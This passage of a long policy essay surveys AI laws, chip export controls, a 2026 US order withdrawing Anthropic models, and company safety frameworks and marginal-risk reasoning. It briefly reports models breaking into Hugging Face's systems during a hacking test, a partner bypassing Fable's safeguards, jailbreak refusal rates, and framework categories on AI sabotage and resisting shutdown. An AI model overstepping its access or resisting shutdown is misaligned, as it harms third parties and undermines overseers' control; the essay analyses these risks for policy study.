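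Anthropic kept its protections despite the disappointing results for novices. In its September 2026 report, the company wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use biological weapons, so it treated Mythos 5.1 as if it could. It also concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons, but restricted access to some advanced biology anyway. Its evidence came mostly from written tests and plans scored by experts.

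METR defends building safeguards early because filters that recognise dangerous requests take months to develop and companies need practice using them. But these filters also hinder the majority of users, who mean no harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% in August 2026 because its filters had been stopping too much harmless work. It continued to block requests on sensitive subjects such as virology and toxicology, which many scientists study to protect people.

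Anthropic now offers the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Like a company that screens DNA orders, Anthropic can help a virologist without giving everyone else the same help.

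## Which AI laws rest on harm to individuals and which on systemic effects?

Anthropic adopted its biology filters voluntarily and can loosen them at any time, but governments have also begun to restrict AI by law. Laws against fake sexual images and intrusive surveillance rest mainly on harm to individuals, while rules for the most capable models and US controls on chip exports rest mainly on what could follow once a dangerous capability is available.

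| Measure | Main argument | What it restricts | Legal force | From proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of banned practices | They violate people's rights | Mostly uses | Fines of up to 7% of turnover | 3 years 9 months, to February 2025 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | They humiliate the people shown | Products | Fines of up to 7% of turnover | About 9 months, to December 2026 |
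| US Take It Down Act | Fake nudes humiliate the people shown | A use (publishing) | Prison, and penalties for platforms | 11 months for the crime, 23 for platforms |
| EU duties for models with "systemic risk" | Large-scale harm to the public | Capabilities, through testing and safeguards | Fines of up to 3% of turnover | 4 years 3 months, to August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Capabilities | None (vetoed) | Never took effect |
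| California's SB 53 | Catastrophe | Nothing directly; developers must publish safety plans | Fines of up to $1 million | 1 year, to January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Much the same as SB 53 | Fines of up to $3 million | 1 year 10 months, to January 2027 |
| US chip export controls | A rival's military power, and surveillance | Capabilities | Criminal and civil penalties | Two weeks or less, in October 2022 |
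| US order to Anthropic | Cyberattacks | Access to two models | Licence requirement | Immediate; lifted after 18 days |

### Bans on what AI does to people

The EU's AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025. Employers may not use AI to infer their staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use AI to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. The objections to both practices would hold even for a single use. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, but it allows exceptions such as looking for a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack, so legislators must have thought that good enough results could justify it.

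One of the eight bans rests more on systemic effects. It prohibits companies from indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Copying one photograph does hardly any harm, but a database of billions of faces lets its owner identify almost anyone in the street.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act, which did not include a ban on "nudification" apps. Members of the European Parliament added the ban in March 2026, and it began to apply on 2 December. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) attributes it to worldwide outrage over non-consensual nudes that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the amendments through, defended the ban on the grounds that the apps harm individuals. He said in the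 European Parliament's *AI Act* press release that they "impact real people, overwhelmingly women" and that their purpose is to humiliate.

The EU ban on "nudification" apps also applies to general image generators such as Grok's. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not sell an AI system designed to make nudified images or child sexual abuse material, or any AI system without reasonable safety measures against making them. An argument about individual victims has therefore led to a limit on what general-purpose products may readily do.

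The same package postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* notes that the new timetable appeared nine days before the first major set of these duties was due to apply. Most will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. These duties also protect individuals, such as applicants rejected by a biased system, so an individual-harm argument doesn't guarantee quick action. Cost seems a better explanation for the difference. Companies across Europe would have had to test and document their high-risk systems, whereas the nudification ban affects few respectable businesses.

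In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 began with a similar harm. A classmate had made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and the images stayed online for months until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar then sponsored a law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. The law doesn't criminalize making a fake nude and keeping it private, whereas the EU ban makes the tools for creating one harder to get.

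### Rules for the most capable models

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that use the models.

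Since nobody could apply this definition directly to hundreds of models, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

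A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Llama 3.1's training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months later, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. It still matched or beat Llama 3.1 on many tests.

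Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing them a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such duties. Legislators added them in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to general-purpose models.

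In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a chemical or biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo yearly audits. Opponents argued that the bill would make developers of freely downloadable models responsible for what other people did with them.

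Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He did not dismiss the danger of catastrophe, but he objected that the bill regulated models by size, so it would apply strict standards to the most basic functions of large models but not to smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The main difference is that SB 53 requires less of developers. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, which most of them already had, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, but it drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits and general duty to prevent harm.

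New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that replaced most of it with rules like California's.

### Chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that companies would need a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and the rules were fully in force two weeks later. Officials cited surveillance and human rights abuses, as well as China's use of AI to modernise its armed forces. The military argument rested on the systemic effects of proliferation to a rival state, since no single chip makes an army more dangerous.

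The controls have also been easy to reverse. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and covered the weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) of some advanced models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than the controls had allowed.

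### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that only selected organisations could use its new model, Mythos, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The White House then drafted an executive order. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that a signing ceremony planned for 21 May was called off at the last minute, after objections from technology executives and doubts among Trump's advisers. A leaked draft gave the government access to new models 90 days before release, and the final version cut this to 30 days.

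Trump signed the order on 2 June. It set up a voluntary review, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which agencies would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models to examine. By its own terms, the order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create such a requirement lawfully.

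A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, the safeguarded public version of Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

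The two sides gave very different reasons for the directive. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and he called the result a working "cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer.

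Anthropic replied with an argument about marginal risk, that withdrawing Fable prevented little if rival models could do the same. But finding a few minor flaws in a demonstration doesn't show how much a skilled attacker could have done with the technique, and the government published no evidence of its own.

Some observers suspected that the June order against Anthropic was revenge for its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had already declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. But on 26 June OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. This suggests that officials were worried about security, though hostility may still explain why Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

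The order's scope fits a worry about rival states better than one about unskilled attackers, since the order would have let American criminals keep using the models. The America First Policy Institute describes the order as keeping the models from foreign adversaries such as China. However, officials were using export law, which restricts foreigners, so the scope may reflect the law they had available more than the argument they accepted.

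Even that law did not clearly apply. Someone who uses Fable over the internet receives its answers, not its weights, and officials have not traditionally treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export. Rozenshtein points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, the answers also don't exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department had earlier said that potential access alone did not count as releasing technology.

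The restriction also gave the Chinese company Z.ai a selling point. The next day, the company released a new model and advertised it as one anyone could download and run anywhere, out of reach of American controls, Lawfare reports. Security executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order because it might help America's adversaries more than it hindered them.

The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the new filter rejected harmless programming requests more often, and that Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations.

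OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely after Axios reported on 8 July that the Trump administration had approved the release. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Adam Conner disagreed in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, arguing that a request is not really voluntary when the government making it has just shut down a competitor's product. He thinks the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review. Otherwise, he warns, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

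The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Until someone publishes the criteria, outsiders cannot check whether officials are responding to a measured danger of cyberattacks or to something else.

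### Harm that nobody can sue over

Smuha argues that even a strict law can miss harm to society if it relies on individuals to complain. In the EU, people who go to court usually have to show that someone has breached their individual rights or directly harmed them. Some of those harmed may never sue, for instance because they don't know about the harm or have consented to it.

A voter might consent to an app analysing her personality, and a campaign could then use what it learns from her to manipulate other voters who never used the app. Those voters may never find out. Everyone in the country has an interest in an honest election, but that interest doesn't give anyone a claim under data protection law.

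Smuha also gives the example of AI in public administration. If software wrongly denies someone a benefit, that person may be able to appeal. But if officials gradually start approving all the software's recommendations because they have a backlog and can't understand how it produced them, nobody is really accountable for any decision, including the correct ones. Someone who received the right benefit has nothing to appeal against. The damage may also take years to appear and involve so many programmers, suppliers and agencies that no court could trace it to one of them.

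Courts have occasionally found a way round this. In the 2019 Urgenda case, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on human rights to order the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Smuha welcomes such cases but doesn't think they are a general solution, because courts typically still require evidence of harm to individuals.

The AI Act provides some of what she wanted. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority without having suffered harm. Many public bodies will also have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before using it, though this duty has been postponed to December 2027. They will give the full assessment to the authority rather than the public. A complaint must allege a breach of the Act, so it cannot address harm caused by the combined effect of systems that all comply. Lund's criticism for the Swedish trade board concerned this kind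 of harm.

### Vague rules and harmless developers

Critics of systemic rules reply that they are too vague to obey. A company can tell whether it is selling an app that undresses people in photos, but it may have no idea whether its model will damage "the society as a whole". Smuha admits that damage to the rule of law is much harder to measure than an oil spill. She suggests breaking interests like the rule of law into parts and tracking them, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. That could help a public body notice a decline, but it would be less useful to a developer who needs to know before release whether a particular model would contribute to one.

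Legislators have mostly dealt with vagueness by using computing power as the trigger. It is easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before they begin. But as DeepSeek-V3 suggests, it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that a developer can stay just under a threshold, or greatly improve a finished model with a little further training. LawAI, in comments to a group advising California on frontier models, recommended computing power as a first filter, alongside tests of capabilities.

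The other complaint is that systemic rules burden developers who have done nothing wrong. They do, because the duties apply before anyone has misused a model. But SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which can afford to publish a safety plan. The complaint was stronger against SB 1047, whose liability provisions were broader, and stronger still against the order to Anthropic, which cut off a huge number of harmless users along with any dangerous ones.

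Laws about individual harm can also be vague or too broad. The AI Act's ban on manipulation is imprecise because it depends on whether a technique "materially" distorts someone's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the Take It Down Act because a platform with 48 hours to respond may delete lawful pictures rather than check them. A narrow prohibition is easier to obey than a broad one, whether the argument for it was about individual harm or systemic effects.

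### One disaster or many small harms?

The laws on frontier models mostly address large disasters, although the term "systemic risk" suggests the slow, cumulative damage that worries Smuha. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in "a single incident". AI-assisted fraud that cost a million people $2,000 each in separate scams would not meet this definition, even though the losses would total $2 billion.

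The EU definition is broad enough to include cumulative harm, and the Act's preamble mentions damage to democratic processes. The voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply has a narrower emphasis. It lists four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Of these, only manipulation is likely to cause mainly cumulative harm.

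The argument for these laws can be systemic even when the feared event is a single attack, if the objection is to making a model like Mythos generally available. But a model that escaped its developer's control could cause a disaster even if no one else had a copy. In that case, each use carries a small chance of enormous harm, as with the experiments on bird flu.

Chip controls come closer to targeting a combined effect, since military advantage depends on having many thousands of chips. The AI Act's transparency rules do too. They began to apply in August 2026 and require labels on deepfakes and a notice when someone is talking to a chatbot. Many harmless fakes together make people doubt genuine footage, and labels could reduce that doubt. However, the Act doesn't classify these rules as addressing systemic risk, and they apply to small companies as well as large ones. They also don't limit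 how many deepfakes anyone can make.

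## How do AI companies decide which capabilities to hold back?

California and New York require large developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, but mostly let the companies decide the contents. The leading developers had already written such plans, usually called safety frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the laws. A framework sets out which capabilities a company considers dangerous, how it will recognise them in a model, and what safeguards it will then apply.

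Companies also have usage policies, which forbid customers from running scams or making fake sexual images. These rules mainly address harm in each use, so a company has the same reason to refuse to make such an image even if a rival's model would make it. Frameworks mainly address what could happen once a capable model is widely available, so what rivals have released matters much more.

### Thresholds

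OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human help once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

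OpenAI adds a risk to its list only if it passes five tests. The capability must have a plausible way of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure could put it right.

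Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. The first covers models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Under the policy, a developer whose model reaches any of these thresholds should be able to make a "strong argument" that the danger is under control.

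Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company does more to prevent it.

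Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach a Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested the model on 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, Astra also found and used two undisclosed flaws. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical. It released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

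In 2025 the framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, and OpenAI seems to have decided much of this in the weeks before the release. It was also responding to an incident in which other models, during a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and that the company needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

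Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to companies deciding for themselves how much risk the public should bear. They contrast this with the early work on nuclear power by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks but let others decide which are acceptable. He also proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, whereas a promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" sets no numerical limit.

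Engineers grade the safety systems in industrial equipment by how often they fail when needed, and the lowest of the four grades allows a failure rate of 1% to 10%. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests. Its 8.5% failure rate would fall in the lowest grade. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the requests were designed to defeat the model and OpenAI has further filters behind it. But a fairer comparison would need an acceptable failure rate, and the framework's thresholds don't give one.

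Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a company selling a product is a poor judge of how much risk everyone else should tolerate. But a numerical limit on that risk would be hard to apply while estimates of the danger vary as widely as they do for biological attacks.

### Harm that arrives slowly

OpenAI's tests work better for sudden disasters than for gradual ones. The table shows how they apply to an epidemic started by a novice with AI help, and to the loss of trust after people have seen too many convincing fake videos.

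| OpenAI's test | Epidemic started by a novice | Loss of trust in video |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly, through exams and laboratory trials | Barely, because the effect comes from many models and many users |
| Severe | Yes | Doubtful, because few deaths or costs can be traced to it |
| Net new since 2021 | Yes, if AI provides real uplift | Partly, because fakes existed but took more work |
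| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Not instantaneous, and perhaps reversible |

Some systemic effects meet the criteria. Lowering the skill needed for an attack does, and a slow harm can pass the last test if nobody could reverse it. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration in AI research might be irremediable. The criteria mostly exclude harms that accumulate slowly, in small steps whose total is hard to measure. They also set a far higher bar for severity than SB 53, whose threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries.

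A practical reason for this is that a framework has to tell a company when to stop a release, and gradual harm rarely provides an obvious moment to stop. A test of one model also can't detect a decline in trust that all models cause together. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers smaller harms, and that a high threshold keeps attention on the worst ones. But that other work doesn't have the same power to hold back a model, so a gradual harm could become very large without ever requiring the company to hold one back.

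Which capabilities a company tracks depends heavily on its criteria, as OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows. OpenAI included persuasion among the risks it tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the definition of the Critical level, which was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. It said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, and that many of the problems required "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It also said it would continue to ban political campaigning with its products and to investigate attempts to use them for covert influence.

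Mowshowitz found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society would have to deal with much of the problem, but thought this did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. That seems right. If a harm needs remedies outside the company, that is a good reason to support labels on AI-generated content, as OpenAI does, but not to drop a threshold, since the developer is still in the best position to find out before release how persuasive a model is.

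Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding "harmful manipulation" to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes situations. That definition would fit an attempt to swing an election better than it would fit the effect of millions of slightly slanted conversations. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for persuasion, and leaves non-catastrophic concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on how AI affects society.

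OpenAI has since returned to persuasion because the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 on complying with European and Californian rules, includes this risk. However, OpenAI (2026) said on publishing it that the Preparedness Framework, which still leaves out persuasion, remained the basis for managing the most serious risks.

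### Marginal risk

If a company withholds an ability that anyone can get elsewhere, its honest customers lose something and attackers lose nothing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a method around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper about models that anyone can download. The method estimates a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to existing tools, in six steps, which fraudulent emails can illustrate:

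1. Identify the threat. Criminals might use a free model to write a personal message to each victim.
2. Estimate the risk without the model. Fraudsters already send enormous numbers of emails, and some are good writers.
3. Look at existing defences. Spam filters and banks' security checks stop many frauds, whoever wrote the message.
4. Find evidence of added risk. It isn't enough to show that the model can write a convincing email. The evidence must show that criminals with the model defraud more people than criminals without it.
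5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, for instance by improving the filters.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty. If writing the email was never the hard part of the crime, a better writer may add very little.

They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps, so the evidence was too weak to establish how much risk open models added in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But they thought open image generators had clearly made the problem of fake sexual images worse, so the method doesn't always favour openness. The trials that compare novices with and without AI are attempts to supply the evidence for the fourth step.

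The best argument for the test is that a restriction harms people even when it prevents no attacks. A hospital that can't use a model to check its software stays vulnerable, and a student in a poor country may have no substitute for a model that is free to download. If attackers already have an equally good tool, the restriction makes nobody safer. People who want a restriction should therefore be able to say which attacks it would prevent.

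### A baseline that moves

The trouble is that each release changes what counts as an existing tool. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each model adds 10% to the risk that was there before. Each company can truthfully say that its own contribution is small. But the increases compound:

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.61

The risk ends up 61% higher than at the start. If everyone accepts a 10% increase each time, every release will pass the test, and after eight releases the risk will have more than doubled.

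This calculation assumes that each model can do something harmful that the previous ones couldn't. If all five had the same capabilities, an attacker with one of them would gain little from the other four, and the total might rise by only about 10%. So the objection is stronger when models keep improving, as they have for several years, than when companies release near-copies of each other's models.

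One solution is to measure from a fixed date. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons assumes that the best AI models date from 2023. The fifth release would then count as part of a 61% increase. But a fixed baseline doesn't measure what a company would achieve by holding back now. With four models already out, withholding the fifth would prevent only about 15 of the 61 percentage points.

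Companies therefore need both figures, one to judge how dangerous the situation has become and the other to judge what their own restraint would change. Anthropic has promised to report when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. These commitments make it harder to hide a rise in total risk behind a series of small increases, but only a rule that applied to all companies could cap the total.

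### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's framework allows its safeguard requirements to change with what other developers release. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

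Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's equally capable model stops half. An attacker blocked by OpenAI can go to the rival, so the stricter filters may prevent few attacks while still getting in the way of honest researchers. The clause letting OpenAI relax its safeguards in response could even discourage carelessness, because a company gains less from weak safeguards if its competitors will promptly relax theirs too.

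But the clause might let OpenAI reduce its own figure to just over half, and OpenAI alone would judge whether the models were comparable and whether the overall risk had risen. The rival might also fix its filters or withdraw its model a month later, leaving OpenAI's model, with its weakened safeguards, as the easier target. A rival can't fix or withdraw copies people have already downloaded, so the argument for relaxing safeguards is stronger when the rival's model is open. Even then, many would-be attackers may lack the hardware or knowledge to run it.

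Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the 2025 revision that added the clause. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were concerned. The company's previous rule was not to release any model above "medium" risk.

Anthropic has changed its commitments for a similar reason. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company separated what it would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.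 It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level has good safety measures, and its own are worse. Neither covers a close contest with at least one careless rival, which should worry outsiders most because the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It is reasonable to admit these limits in advance, since a promise that a company would break under pressure isn't worth much. But outsiders now have much less to hold the company to if such a contest happens.

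### What the Mythos restriction bought

Anthropic's best-known decision to hold back a model, its restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, was not based on any of its policy's thresholds. The policy had no threshold for cybersecurity at the time, and the July version still has none. A revision that took effect on 2 April made clear that the company might hold back a model even when its commitments about competitors didn't require it. The organisations with access could use the model to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

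Most people who look for flaws in software want to fix them. Banks search their own systems, and volunteers check free programs that millions of people rely on. So nearly every use of Mythos Preview would probably have been acceptable by itself. The argument for restricting the model was that wide access would also help people who could not otherwise break into systems, and they might exploit flaws faster than the owners could repair them.

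In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. If that is right, the restriction hurt defenders less than it might seem, because other models could do much of the searching. Defenders still lost some help in building working attacks, which are often the best way to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix first.

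Marginal risk reasoning supports restricting a model most strongly when it is far ahead of anything else available, and less as others catch up. In April, Anthropic cited the leap in ability to justify restriction. In June, when the government ordered it to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it replied that other public models could find the same flaws. The two positions are consistent only if the facts changed or the safeguards on Fable worked as well as Anthropic thought.

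Open-weight models partly determine how long a restriction can keep an ability scarce, because nobody can withdraw them or monitor how people use them. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) estimated that they trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber ability. They seem to be closer in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) put the best of them about three months behind the best public closed models.

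If the gap in cybersecurity applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it by October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend. If open models instead stayed six to seven months behind that trend, they would need 13 or 14 months and catch up in May or June 2027. Adding the two estimates is crude, because the October figure may already reflect Mythos Preview's jump ahead of the trend. Still, the restriction probably meant that nobody could download an equivalent for between half a year and a little over a year.

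Closed models from other companies could have ended the head start sooner. Astra appeared five months after Mythos Preview, and if OpenAI had released it without limits, Anthropic's restraint would have been worth much less from then on. OpenAI limited it too, and acknowledged a similar drawback. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company accepted that its limits would block some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies trying to protect themselves. OpenAI also wrote in its cybersecurity action plan that the most advanced hacking abilities were unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long.

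Anthropic used part of the time to build safeguards, and about two months later it released Fable 5, which passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders looked for flaws, but repairs have been slow. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) cites a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some repairs may be missing from the ledger, and some of the reports were probably recent. Flaws that are still open when a downloadable model can exploit them will be as dangerous as if Anthropic had never held Mythos Preview back.

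## Has the argument about an AI race slowed AI development?

A company that spends an extra three months testing an AI model may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't. Since 2023, researchers, employees of AI companies and some chief executives have argued that this pressure makes AI development dangerously fast, and that developers should slow down together. Tens of thousands of people have signed statements saying so. The only slowdown that seems to have resulted from the argument so far is a delay of a few weeks at one company. The US government has more often treated the race as a reason to go faster.

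### How a race wears away safety

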